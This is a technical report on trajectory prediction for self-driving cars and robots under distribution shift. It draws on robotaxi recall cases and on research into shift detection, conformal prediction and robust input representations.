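Cruise traced the fault to software released on 12 January 2023, ten weeks before the crash. This counts against distribution shift as the main explanation, because the software had changed and the streets presumably had not. Articulated buses are also common in San Francisco. It may still have been rare in any training data for the front of the bus to disappear from view and the bus then to brake close to the car, but a poor method of tracking hidden objects would explain the crash equally well.

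Cruise installed new software on all 300 affected systems within two days and said that the scenario would not recur, but it did not describe the change. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029*, Cruise's standard NHTSA form for the recall, lists both the cause and the component as "NR", for "not reported", so the public cannot tell whether the faulty part was learned.

### Phoenix, December 2023

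On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards along a centre turn lane, with the pickup at an angle and partly in the lane to the right. A Waymo car in that lane approached from behind and hit the pickup. The tow truck didn't stop, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither car had passengers, and nobody was injured.

According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the pickup's rearmost axle was steered to one side, so the pickup stayed at an angle and could not follow directly behind the tow truck. In *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), Waymo attributes its cars' incorrect forecasts to this "persistent orientation mismatch".

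Waymo did not publish the forecast paths, but a simple example shows how a vehicle's orientation could cause a prediction error. Suppose the two trucks are moving straight ahead at 10 m/s and the pickup is turned 15° from the direction of travel. A predictor that projects each vehicle's motion along its own axis would place the pickup about 5 m to one side after two seconds, more than the width of a lane. The planner might then treat the lane as clear. The constant-velocity rule would have done better because it extends the pickup's past motion.

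This is the most plausible example of distribution shift among the three cases. Two cars made the same mistake within minutes, so a random sensor fault is unlikely. The arrangement was also unusual, and a learned predictor trained on almost no examples of vehicles moving at an angle to their axis could easily have relied too much on orientation. That would be a covariate shift, since both the angle and the past motion were observable.

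However, a hand-written motion model with the same assumption would have failed in the same way. Waymo reported no cause, and although NHTSA told the company to identify the component involved, the recall report lists only Waymo's fifth-generation driving system. Waymo's researchers have published learned predictors such as MotionLM, but that doesn't show that these cars used one. The company updated all 444 affected vehicles between 20 December and 12 January but didn't say how the new software handled towed vehicles.

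### Other recalls that involve prediction

An earlier Cruise crash closely resembles the left-turn example used throughout this report. In June 2022, a driverless Cruise car was turning left across oncoming traffic when another car approached at about 40 mph in a lane reserved for buses and right turns. The speed limit was 25 mph. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), the software predicted that the oncoming car would turn right, into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car braked hard in mid-turn, and the other car went straight and hit the Cruise car's rear corner.

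The lane markings made a right turn a reasonable forecast, but markings are a less reliable guide to what a speeding driver will do. If a learned predictor's training data included few such drivers, its error could have been transfer loss. Even a predictor with ample data on them might have put most of its probability on a right turn, and the planner should then have allowed for the possibility that the driver would not turn. Cruise temporarily disabled unprotected left turns, then released software that it said had better predictions and would have chosen a path that avoided the crash.

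Zoox, another robotaxi company, blamed prediction for a crash in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes a car that creeps out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stops. Above 40 mph, the robotaxi could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would keep going, and plan its path accordingly. For example, a planner might steer to pass behind the car, which would still be in the way.

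Zoox's wording suggests that the predictor's probabilities were wrong, an error that minFDE does not penalise. Cars often creep out of driveways, so the error Zoox describes could have happened in a familiar scene. The company updated 270 vehicles but did not say whether the predictor was learned or how it had changed.

The role of prediction is harder to isolate in recalls for unnecessary braking. Zoox reported that a test vehicle braked too hard for a cyclist beside it and that a motorcycle then hit the vehicle from behind. The software may have forecast that the cyclist would swerve, misjudged the cyclist's position, or planned too cautiously. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* attributes a reduction in unexpected braking to updates in perception, prediction and planning, without separating their effects.

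### Waymo's recalls in 2026

Waymo issued four recalls in 2026 after its cars mishandled floods, construction zones, closed lanes and police signals. Most of these incidents do not seem to be failures of motion prediction, although the conditions were unfamiliar in the everyday sense, because knowing exactly how everyone else would move would have made little difference. That knowledge should, however, have prevented the collisions in Tempe, San Francisco and Phoenix.

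On 20 April, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a 40 mph road. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable and slowed down, but drove on. It recognised the hazard but responded badly, and no other road user was involved. Waymo restricted where and when its cars could operate while it developed a permanent remedy.

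**Freeway construction zones.** In April, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones six times. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says its software sometimes failed to recognise the zones and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, which it does not identify. A bad forecast might have contributed if one of those hazards was a car that the software wrongly expected to cut in, but the remedy improved recognition of construction zones, changed the priorities and reduced speed.

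Waymo resumed freeway driving in late June, but AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports 11 more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision. California banned the cars from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide and filed another recall.

Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes a related incident that looks more like a prediction failure. A Waymo car tried to drive past a rolling roadblock, in which a police car weaves across all the lanes to hold traffic back. Better forecasts of the police car's path might only have helped the Waymo car find a gap, because they would not have indicated that passing was forbidden.

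**Manually controlled intersections.** On 8 May, a Waymo car stopped when an officer directing traffic signalled it to. AutoSpies reports that passing traffic then blocked the car's view of the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

Knowing exactly how everyone else would move would have prevented this crash, because that would have included the hidden vehicle. But a predictor normally forecasts only the motion of road users that perception has detected, and the car should have stayed put regardless of its forecast. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo's update, completed on 6 November, was meant to improve responses to manual commands. As in Tempe, the system apparently failed to retain earlier information, in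 this case an instruction rather than a motion history.

### Why incident records can't give failure rates

Calculating how often a predictor fails under a particular shift requires knowing how many times it encountered that shift, including the times when nothing went wrong. Waymo describes encounters like the one with the towed pickup as exceptionally rare but gives no count. Two of its cars hit the pickup, and the company doesn't say whether others passed it safely. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) cites 170 million driverless miles but not how many involved a vehicle towed at an angle, so the failure rate can't be calculated from that total.

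Cruise reported that its 2022 crash was the only such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns across traffic. With only one event, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.02 to 4.5 crashes per 100,000 turns. This range applies to left turns in general, and the rate could be far higher when an oncoming car speeds along a turn-only lane.

A wrong forecast leaves no public record if another driver brakes in time or the planner is cautious enough to avoid a crash. Some recorded crashes may also have begun with a bad forecast that nobody identified. The NTSB lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test vehicles in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test vehicle from behind. Some of these could have happened because the test vehicle wrongly predicted a conflict and braked needlessly, but inattentive drivers could also explain them.

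Routine crash reports don't contain enough information to tell the difference. Waymo's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2025), which the company filed under NHTSA's Standing General Order on automated vehicles, includes the weather, the road type and whether the car was within its approved operating conditions, but it has no field for the paths the car forecast for other road users. The exact date and street names have also been removed from Waymo's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), which makes it harder to match with other evidence. The Tempe timeline is unusually detailed because investigators obtained the vehicle's internal data, but it still gives no probabilities for the different forecast paths.

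A company's statement that it has fixed a problem is weak evidence about the cause unless someone tests the fix independently. In December 2025, Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) described a remedy for cars that stopped for school buses but started moving again too soon. The Straits Times reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry into the remedy in November 2026, after many more incidents, most of which occurred after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

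Part 573 reports cover motor vehicles and their equipment. Pavement delivery robots would normally fall outside this reporting system, so the lack of a recall is not evidence of how well they predict pedestrians' movements.

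## Tests of whether a predictor can recognise an unfamiliar scene

A wrong forecast is less dangerous if a warning comes with it. The car waiting to turn left can let the oncoming car pass, a delivery robot can slow down, and either machine can switch to a simpler predictor. Each response causes delay, so warnings help only if most of them accompany bad forecasts.

### Three different aims

Research on this problem has three aims, which need different tests:

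- **Shift detection** means telling whether a scene differs from the training data. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random shifted scene above a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 50%.
- **Error prediction** means ranking forecasts by how far off they will turn out to be.
- **Calibration** means giving probabilities that match frequencies. If a predictor gives yielding a 90% probability in many scenes, drivers should yield in about 90% of them.

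Suppose a company trains a predictor on dry streets in Moscow and uses it on a snowy day in Michigan. The predictor forecasts that a car driving at a steady 10 m/s along an empty, straight road will be 50 m further on in five seconds. The forecast is almost exact, even though the place and the weather are new. A shift detector should raise an alarm here, although an error predictor should not.

Suppose that at a familiar T-junction in Moscow, half of the drivers who approach without indicating turn left and half turn right. A predictor that outputs a single path will be badly wrong about half the time, even if its training data included thousands of such approaches. Only the error predictor should raise an alarm here, because the scene is familiar but the car's path is hard to predict. A forecast of 50% for each turn would be perfectly calibrated but would still leave the car's direction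 uncertain.

### From dry Moscow streets to Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor

*Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) introduced a dataset for testing a model's accuracy under distribution shift together with its uncertainty estimates. The driving part contains 600,000 scenes from the self-driving cars of Yandex, a Russian technology company. The scenes come from Moscow, Skolkovo and Innopolis in Russia, Tel Aviv and Modiin in Israel, and Ann Arbor in Michigan. Each has five seconds of history and five of future.

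The standard split uses 388,406 Moscow scenes without rain or snow for training. The test set combines another 26,865 dry Moscow scenes with 9,939 shifted scenes recorded in all weather conditions in Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor. The other three locations provide shifted scenes for development.

This split mainly tests a change of city. It leaves out Moscow scenes with rain or snow, so no test scene differs from the training data in weather alone. The team's counts imply that at most 21% of the shifted test scenes have rain, sleet or snow. The evaluation data include about 3,700 unused wet or snowy Moscow scenes, which would allow a separate test of weather.

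Malinin and colleagues tested a recurrent network that imitates recorded drivers and the Deep Imitative Model, which also appeared in CARNOVEL. They ran each alone and as an ensemble of five copies trained from different random starting points. The table gives errors in metres for the best of up to five paths.

| Predictor | minADE, Moscow | minADE, new cities | minFDE, Moscow | minFDE, new cities |
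|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 0.829 | 1.084 | 1.733 | 2.420 |
| Recurrent network, ensemble | 0.777 | 1.014 | 1.636 | 2.278 |
| Deep Imitative Model | 0.759 | 0.942 | 1.511 | 1.983 |
| Deep Imitative Model, ensemble | 0.728 | 0.918 | 1.493 | 2.000 |

The final error was 31% to 40% higher in the new cities. An ensemble lowered most errors slightly but did not narrow the relative gap. The team trained no model on Tel Aviv or Ann Arbor, so the gap combines transfer loss with any difference in difficulty between cities. The errors also don't represent average driving, because the team favoured scenes in which the fleet's own predictor had made mistakes.

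### Retention curves

To measure how well errors can be predicted, Malinin and colleagues give each forecast an uncertainty score. Each network in the ensemble estimates how likely each proposed path is. They average these estimates over the networks and the five best paths, then reverse the sign, so a low likelihood means high uncertainty.

A retention curve shows how much error remains when someone who knows the answer takes over the least certain forecasts. To simulate this, researchers replace the predictor's forecasts with the recorded motion, starting with the most uncertain. The curve plots the average error over all cases against the share of the predictor's own forecasts that remain.

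Suppose five forecasts have errors of 0.5, 0.5, 1, 2 and 6 m, which average 2 m. If the worst forecast also has the highest uncertainty, replacing it cuts the average to 0.8 m. Replacing a forecast at random would cut it to 1.6 m on average, and replacing one of the two best would cut it only to 1.9 m. The area under the curve is small if the forecasts are accurate, if the uncertainty scores rank them correctly by error, or both.

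The ensemble of recurrent networks had an average error of 1.082 m when each path was weighted by its probability. Replacing forecasts in random order would reduce the error in a straight line, and the area under that line would be 0.541, half the average error. Replacing them in order of uncertainty gave an area of 0.258, so the uncertainty scores were good at picking out bad forecasts. But they were almost useless for distinguishing the new cities from Moscow, with an AUROC of 52.1%. The Deep Imitative Model's ensemble showed the same contrast, with an area of 0.411 against 0.745 for random order and an AUROC of 50.9%.

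Malinin and colleagues suggest that shift was hard to detect because the future is often ambiguous in familiar scenes too. They also favoured scenes that had confused the fleet's predictor, which may have made the Moscow scenes unusually hard and the shift even harder to detect.

The best measure of uncertainty can depend on its purpose. In tests on a separate weather-forecasting part of the dataset, disagreement among the models was better than total uncertainty at detecting unfamiliar climates and seasons (AUROC 79.9% against 66.0%), but total uncertainty was better at identifying inaccurate temperature forecasts.

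Retention curves overstate the practical benefit of a warning in driving, because they are calculated as if each uncertain forecast were replaced with a perfect one. A remote operator can't know whether an oncoming driver will brake. After a warning, the vehicle can only act more cautiously, which does not always prevent a collision.

### Forecasting the second half of the past

A predictor's error would be a natural warning sign, but nobody can measure it until the future has happened. In *Forecasting the Past*, De Vita and colleagues get round this by setting the network a forecasting task whose answer is already available:

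1. They take a trained predictor and freeze its encoder, the part that condenses the scene into a list of numbers. The predictor's ordinary forecasts therefore stay the same.
2. They split the observed history into two halves. For Shifts, these are the first 12 positions and the next 13. Interpolation stretches the halves to the lengths that the original network expects for a history and a forecast.
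3. They train a new decoder to forecast the second half from the encoder's summary of the first. It outputs several possible paths, each with a probability and a spread. The loss, L, is the negative log-likelihood of what the road user did.
4. In use, the second half of the history has already happened, so the system can compute L at once. It then computes the gradient of L with respect to h, the values that enter the decoder's last layer. The gradient measures how strongly L would respond to small changes in those values.
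5. The alarm score is the gradient's length, S = ‖∇ₕL‖. A scene triggers an alarm if S is above a chosen threshold.

The gradient can distinguish cases that have nearly the same loss. Suppose a decoder outputs a single position with a spread σ, and the road user ends up 1 m away from it. Leaving out a constant, the loss is 1/(2σ²) + ln σ, and its gradient with respect to the predicted position has size 1/σ². A vague forecast with a spread of 4 m has a loss of 1.42 and a gradient of 0.06, while a confident one with a spread of 0.5 m has a loss of 1.31 and a gradient of 4. In the team's tests on Shifts, the loss had an AUROC of 51.0%, about the same as guessing, and the gradient reached 71.0%.

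The best earlier method in the comparison, which models the distribution of the encoder's summaries, reached 56.8%. On Argoverse 1, where the team had removed certain manoeuvres from the training data, the gradient score reached 70.3% for left turns (against 55.2% for the best alternative), 71.3% for right turns (against 61.0%) and 79.2% for fast tracks (against 70.8%).

The Argoverse results are less convincing than the Shifts result. They varied more between training runs, and the removed manoeuvres often produced smaller gradients than ordinary driving did, the opposite of what the method assumes. The team attributes this to unstable training after so much data was removed. An operator would have to set the alarm to flag either high scores or low ones before the shift occurs, and the wrong choice would turn an AUROC of 71% into 29%.

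De Vita and colleagues also tested the score as a collision warning in a simple driving simulator. They compared 1,000 safe drives with 1,000 that ended in a crash, using the score from one second before impact. The AUROC was 99.9% for merging, 96.1% at an intersection and 95.8% at a roundabout. Computing the score took 3 to 4 milliseconds. However, a car travelling at 15 m/s and braking at 7 m/s² would still be moving at 8 m/s after one second, so a warning that late might only make the crash less severe.

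For Shifts, the team reports how well the score separates the cities but not whether forecast errors tend to be large when scores are high. The score also depends only on the observed past, so it cannot detect that drivers in a new city yield less often if they approach junctions the same way as drivers in familiar cities.

### What an AUROC of 71% means in use

An AUROC doesn't directly show how many shifted scenes a detector would catch. That also depends on the threshold and on the distribution of the scores. The calculation below assumes that scores follow a normal distribution in both ordinary and shifted scenes, with the same spread. The distance d between the two averages, in standard deviations, then follows from

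AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. An AUROC of 71% gives d = 0.78. To limit false alarms to 5% of ordinary scenes, the threshold must be 1.645 standard deviations above their average. That is 0.86 standard deviations above the average for shifted scenes, so only about 19% of shifted scenes trigger an alarm.

If 1% of 10,000 scenes are shifted, the detector catches 19 of the 100 shifted scenes. It also raises 495 false alarms among the other 9,900, so only about 4% of its alarms are correct. The table repeats the calculation for other results in *Forecasting the Past*.

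| AUROC | Shifted scenes caught, with 5% false alarms | Alarms that are right, if 1% of scenes are shifted |
|---|---|---|
| 56.8% (earlier method, Shifts) | 8% | 2% |
| 71.0% (gradient, Shifts) | 19% | 4% |
| 79.2% (gradient, fast tracks) | 31% | 6% |
| 96.1% (gradient, simulated intersection) | 80% | 14% |

With an AUROC of 71%, lowering the threshold enough to catch 80% of shifted scenes would cause false alarms in about 52% of ordinary scenes. Even a 5% false-alarm rate would produce three false alarms a minute if the vehicle checked one new scene every second. A vehicle that braked for each of them would be unpleasant to ride in and might be hit from behind.

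These figures depend on how common shifted scenes are. Shifted scenes make up 27% of the Shifts test set, and at that rate 59% of alarms would be correct. The normal distributions are also an assumption. If shifted scenes sometimes produced extremely high scores, the detector would catch more of them at the same false-alarm rate.

Combining alarms from many scenes can make a weak detector useful. Among 100 independent scenes, such a detector would raise about five alarms in a familiar city and about 19 in a new one, and a company monitoring its fleet could notice that difference quickly. Combining alarms doesn't help with a single unusual event, such as the towed pickup in Phoenix, where the vehicle has only a few seconds to respond.

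### Conformal prediction

Some researchers try to build calibration into the predictor. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification* does this using driving rules, such as where vehicles must stop, and reports substantially better calibration in an evaluation that included tests across nuScenes locations. Conformal prediction instead leaves the predictor unchanged and draws a region around its forecast that should contain the true outcome with a chosen probability.

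The basic method takes K calibration scenarios that the predictor has not trained on and measures the distance between the forecast and recorded end points in each. If the acceptable miss rate is δ, the radius of the region is the ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉-th smallest of these distances, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 1,000 scenarios and a miss rate of 10%, the radius is the 901st smallest distance.

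The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 1,001 ranks, so the chance that it is among the smallest 901 is 901/1,001, or just over 90%. The guarantee holds even if the predictor is inaccurate, but a poor predictor will produce a large region.

Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, tested the method on nuScenes, using the constant-velocity rule to forecast six seconds ahead. The prediction regions for 90% coverage had an average radius of 24.0 m. A circle 48 m across would contain most of the places a car could reach at a junction, so the region was valid but would be little help to a planner.

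The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. When Long and colleagues repeated the test with 1,000 different sets, coverage reached 90% for only 55% of them. Versions designed to meet the target for at least 90% of calibration sets needed radii of 24.8 to 26.8 m. The guarantee does not apply to each kind of scene separately, so high coverage of straight driving can hide low coverage of turns.

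### How shift breaks the guarantee

If calibration and test scenes come from different distributions, the error on a test scene is no longer equally likely to take any rank among the calibration errors. Long and colleagues calibrated on vehicles driving straight and tested on turning ones. With a radius of 20.3 m, coverage was 66.9% instead of the intended 90%.

Calibrating in Boston and testing in Singapore made almost no difference. In 90% of cases, the error was below 23.9 m in one city and 23.7 m in the other. The team explains that the constant-velocity rule's error depends on how vehicles move, not on the city. The test did not include a network trained in Boston, which could behave differently because it may also have learned local layouts and habits.

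A shift can also make prediction regions larger than necessary. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) calibrated a learned predictor on slow nuScenes vehicles and tested it on fast ones, which were easier to predict, and coverage rose to 99.8%. The paper tested only this direction, although it takes the result as confirmation that coverage survives a speed shift. Calibrating on the fast vehicles would have produced smaller regions, which would probably have missed too many of the slow vehicles.

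The same paper applied the leave-one-out procedure to ETH/UCY, but used half of each held-out part for calibration and the other half for testing. Average coverage was 90.9%, even though the predictor had not trained on the test scene. The theory predicts this because the calibration and test cases came from the same place. A company that moves a robot to a new station could therefore keep the predictor and restore coverage by calibrating it on local recordings, although the prediction regions might be large.

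When there are no local recordings, the region can be enlarged to allow for shift. Long and colleagues assume that errors grow by at most η metres, except in a fraction ρ of cases, where they can change by any amount. With η = 5 and ρ = 0.05, the method takes roughly the 95th percentile of the calibration errors instead of the 90th, then adds 5 m. In the test on turning vehicles, this gave a radius of 30.2 m and coverage of 90.5%. A stricter version gave a radius of 36.7 m and coverage of 96.9%.

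Someone still has to choose the allowance before knowing how large the shift will be. *When Environments Shift* (2026) uses similarly enlarged regions to plan around other road users, and its guarantee also holds only if the shift stays within an assumed limit.

### Updating the region as outcomes arrive

Online conformal methods adjust the region after each outcome. Let qₜ be the radius at step t, and let eₜ be 1 if the outcome fell outside the region and 0 if it fell inside. A simple rule is

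qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + η(eₜ − δ)

Here η is a step size. With δ = 0.1 and η = 1 m, each miss widens the radius by 0.9 m and each hit narrows it by 0.1 m. The two balance when one outcome in ten is a miss. Adding up the changes over T steps gives

average miss rate = δ + (final radius − initial radius) / (ηT)

As long as the radius stays within fixed limits, the last term shrinks towards zero as T grows, so the long-run miss rate approaches 10% however the distribution changes. Unlike a detector that looks only at the observed past, this method can respond when drivers yield less often, because it uses what they did after each prediction.

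The guarantee holds over the long run, so it permits many misses just after a change. In the straight-to-turning test, the radius would have to grow by about 9.5 m. With coverage at 67%, the rule above would at first add 0.23 m per forecast on average, and less as coverage improved. Reaching the target would take more than 40 forecasts, and each outcome would arrive six seconds after its forecast, so a vehicle meeting one unusual driver gets no benefit.

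*CUQDS* (Huang, He and Miao, 2025) applied an online calibration method to learned predictors on Argoverse 1, with a target of 90% coverage. The width of each interval is a multiple of an estimated spread, and the method updates that multiple after each sequence. For LaneGCN, a fixed multiple covered only 40.2% of outcomes, and online updating raised this to 74.6%. Across four predictors, online coverage ranged from 71.6% to 83.2%, compared with 49.7% to 60.3% without calibration.

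The online method was a large improvement, but it did not reach its target for any predictor. Its rule keeps widening the intervals as long as misses stay above 10%, so the steps were probably too small to reach the target within the 39,472 test sequences.

The 40.2% should also be treated with caution, because the test sequences came from the same two cities as the calibration data and Huang and colleagues did not construct a shift. Under those conditions, a fixed multiple should have covered close to 90%, but it did worse than no calibration. The paper gives different formulas for the spread in training and testing, which could itself have upset the calibration. The result shows that updating can correct a large mismatch, but not how well it would work in an unfamiliar city.

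Using the regions can itself cause a shift, because a robot given larger regions will wait more often and people will respond to that. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) proposes running the robot with its current regions, recalibrating on the motion it records, and repeating until the regions settle. The robot would need fresh calibration data after a change of planner.

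## Experiments that change the model or its training data

Researchers can test a suspected cause of lost accuracy by fixing it. If changing how a predictor represents roads reduces the accuracy it loses in unfamiliar scenes, the old representation probably caused some of the loss. This inference is sound only if nothing else about the predictor changed and its error on unfamiliar scenes fell. A smaller gap between familiar and unfamiliar scenes is not enough, because the gap can also shrink when the predictor gets worse on familiar scenes. SafeShift's fix, for example, cut predicted collisions by similar proportions in ordinary and risky scenes, so it revealed little about the effect of the shift itself.

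### Coordinates that follow the lane

Ye and colleagues tested their lane-based Frenét coordinates on their ten clusters of Argoverse 1 scenarios. To form the clusters, they described each of 245,414 scenarios by 21 features, such as how sharply the lane turns, and reduced these to two numbers. The three clusters held out for testing contain 66,412 scenarios.

Their repair, Frenét+, works in four steps:

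1. For each nearby centreline, it calculates the average distance between the car's past positions and the line. The reciprocal of that distance is a score for closeness.
2. It slides the centreline over to the car's current position and measures the distance again. The reciprocal is now a score for shape, which doesn't depend on how far off-centre the car drives.
3. It picks the centreline with the highest total and converts the car's positions to distances along and away from that line.
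4. The predictor learns and forecasts in these coordinates, and a reverse conversion puts its forecasts back on the map.

The table gives minFDE in metres for the best of six paths.

| Predictor | Familiar layouts | New layouts | Familiar layouts, lane coordinates | New layouts, lane coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour with map | 1.39 | 3.75 | 1.72 | 2.02 |
| LSTM with map | 4.42 | 4.73 | 4.43 | 4.45 |
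| WIMP | 1.12 | 1.25 | 1.13 | 1.15 |
| LaneGCN | 1.10 | 1.16 | 1.10 | 1.12 |
| HiVT | 1.21 | 1.38 | 1.24 | 1.26 |

Converting the coordinates shrank the gap between errors on new and familiar layouts by 70% to 92%, depending on the predictor. Errors on new layouts fell in every case while errors on familiar ones rose slightly, so the improvement was limited to new layouts. The original coordinates therefore caused most of the gap. The nearest-neighbour method improved the most, presumably because it can only reuse paths it has stored.

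However, the team sorted the scenarios largely by lane geometry, which is the difference that lane coordinates remove. The result doesn't show how much coordinates matter when the drivers, the map format or the sensors change too. Newer networks may also gain less from lane coordinates, since MTR's distance errors rose only slightly when Stoler and colleagues applied the same clustering to Waymo's data.

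The method also depends on picking the right lane. If it picks the straight lane at a fork and the car takes the bend, the car's path has the same coordinates as without the conversion, so the network again has to learn a separate path for every radius.

For people who don't follow lanes, the conversion can create the problem it solves for cars, because the same movement is described differently depending on how the lane bends. Suppose a pedestrian starts on a lane's centreline and walks 10 m in a straight line, heading in the lane's direction. If the lane is straight, the walk ends 10 m along it with no offset. If the lane bends left with a radius of 20 m, the walk ends 9.3 m along it and 2.4 m to its right. Ye and colleagues report no results for pedestrians. Schöller and colleagues made the closest equivalent change for pedestrians when they replaced absolute positions with steps, which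 doesn't require a map.

### Paths and maps as polynomials

In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving via Polynomial Representations*, Yao, Yan and colleagues (2024) restricted a predictor's inputs and outputs to polynomials. Their network, EP ("Everything Polynomial"), receives five seconds of each road user's motion as a fifth-degree polynomial, so six control points replace 50 recorded positions. It receives lanes and crossings as cubic curves. The network predicts a road user's position, velocity and acceleration three and six seconds ahead. Together with the current position, these values determine a sixth-degree polynomial, which is the forecast path.

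This restriction could help in two ways. A smooth curve leaves out most of the jitter in a track, and jitter differs between datasets. Using curves for lanes also removes a difference in map format. Argoverse 2 describes a straight lane by its two end points, while Waymo's dataset gives a string of points along it, so a network given these points receives different inputs for identical roads. A cubic curve describes the lane with four control points in both datasets.

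The team compared EP with QCNet and Forecast-MAE (FMAE), which both take sequences of points as input. EP has about 345,000 parameters, FMAE 1.9 million and QCNet 7.6 million. The benchmark scores forecasts for one chosen road user per scenario, but the networks also train on the others. QCNet and a version of EP called EP-Q learn to forecast six paths for every road user, with all road users weighted equally. FMAE and another version of EP, EP-F, learn to forecast six paths for the scored road user and only one for each of the others.

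*Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (Yao, 2026) gives results for training on Argoverse 2 and testing on Waymo's data, and for the reverse. The table shows minADE in metres over six modes and 4.1 seconds.

| Predictor | Error, Argoverse 2 → Waymo | Transfer loss | Error, Waymo → Argoverse 2 | Transfer loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet | 0.516 | 0.168 | 0.678 | 0.278 |
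| FMAE | 0.718 | 0.344 | 0.699 | 0.276 |
| EP-F | 0.608 | 0.239 | 0.687 | 0.211 |
| EP-Q | 0.530 | 0.171 | 0.611 | 0.120 |

Yao and colleagues measure robustness by how much error rises from the familiar dataset to the new one. After training on Argoverse 2, EP-Q's error rose by only 0.039 m, compared with 0.116 m for QCNet. But the two networks had nearly the same transfer loss, and QCNet's error on Waymo was slightly lower. EP-Q had a clearer advantage when only the most probable path was scored (1.139 m against 1.315 m) and when the networks were trained on Waymo and tested on Argoverse 2.

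The restriction reduced accuracy on familiar data. On Argoverse 2's official test, which scores six-second predictions, EP-Q's minADE was 0.841 m, compared with 0.643 m for QCNet.

### Separating size, representation and practice

EP differs from competing models in several ways, so its results alone don't show which difference mattered. To test the effect of size, Yao and colleagues shrank FMAE to 313,000 parameters and QCNet to 413,000. On Waymo's data, EP still lost less accuracy than either small model, and it had lower six-mode errors than the small QCNet. EP's low parameter count alone therefore doesn't explain its robustness.

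The team also trained every network on the scored road users alone, which removes the differences in practice. EP then had the highest minADE on Argoverse 2 (0.483 m, against 0.444 m for QCNet and 0.454 m for FMAE) and the lowest on Waymo's data (0.626 m, against 0.661 m and 0.733 m). This reversal is the best evidence that the polynomials themselves help, but it isn't conclusive because the networks also differ in internal structure. Feeding point sequences to an otherwise unchanged EP would isolate the effect of the polynomials.

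Training on all road users, rather than only the scored ones, had a larger effect. It reduced QCNet's error from 0.661 to 0.516 m on Waymo's data, but only from 0.444 to 0.400 m on Argoverse 2. EP-Q's error fell from 0.626 to 0.530 m on Waymo's data but rose slightly on Argoverse 2, from 0.483 to 0.491 m. A developer who tested EP-Q only on Argoverse 2, the familiar dataset, would have rejected the change. The change probably helps because the other road users include many kinds of motion that the rules for choosing scored ones exclude.

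For QCNet trained on Waymo, the percentages Yao reports imply that the extra practice also reduced error on Argoverse 2, from about 0.71 to 0.68 m. Yao nevertheless describes robustness as slightly worse, because error rose by 0.330 m between Waymo and Argoverse 2 with the extra practice and by 0.325 m without it. The rise was no smaller with the practice because error on Waymo fell by about as much as error on Argoverse 2.

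Extra training data can also make predictions worse. When Yao and colleagues added mirror images of the Argoverse 2 scenarios, EP-F's final error for its most probable path fell from 2.56 to 2.50 m on Argoverse 2 but rose from 3.45 to 3.53 m on Waymo. Mirrored American traffic drives on the left, and neither test set includes left-hand traffic. The differences are small, and the team also doubled the batch size for this run, so the mirroring may not be the whole cause.

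Polynomials can represent motion without reference to lanes, and the team found that fifth-degree curves suit the five-second histories of pedestrians and cyclists as well as those of vehicles. A robot in a crowd could therefore use them, although the study doesn't evaluate predictions for pedestrians separately. Polynomials can't supply information missing from the inputs, and Yao notes that EP's inputs leave out barriers, turn signals and pedestrians' posture, all of which can affect motion.

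### Training on a larger dataset

For all four networks, six-mode minADE rose more when they were trained on Waymo and tested on Argoverse 2 than when they were trained on Argoverse 2 and tested on Waymo, even though Waymo supplied more than twice as many training scenarios.

Only QCNet, however, had a larger transfer loss after training on Waymo, and this holds for average and final errors with either one path or six. For FMAE, EP-F and EP-Q, the larger rise in error came from Argoverse 2's harder scenarios. The comparison favours Waymo, because the Waymo models were trained on the same 4.1 seconds used for scoring, while the Argoverse 2 models were trained on six. The larger dataset had no clear benefit here, but it also did no general harm.

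Yao suggests that the poor results after training on Waymo may be due to unsuitable training settings, as well as the easier scenarios and cleaner tracks mentioned earlier. Each explanation can be partly checked against the same figures.

**Easier training scenarios.** Yao and colleagues confirmed in their 2025 study that, with the longer histories, Waymo's road users stay closer to constant velocity during the forecast period. This helps explain why Waymo's scenarios were easier, but it doesn't show that training on them produced worse predictors. Three of the four networks had a smaller transfer loss after training on Waymo's scenarios.

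Noise in the tracks can't be the only cause of the performance drops. QCNet and FMAE, which read raw points, had the largest drops in the move from clean data to the noisier Argoverse 2, as we would expect if training on clean data left networks unprepared for noise. But FMAE's performance dropped even more in the move from noisy data to clean data.

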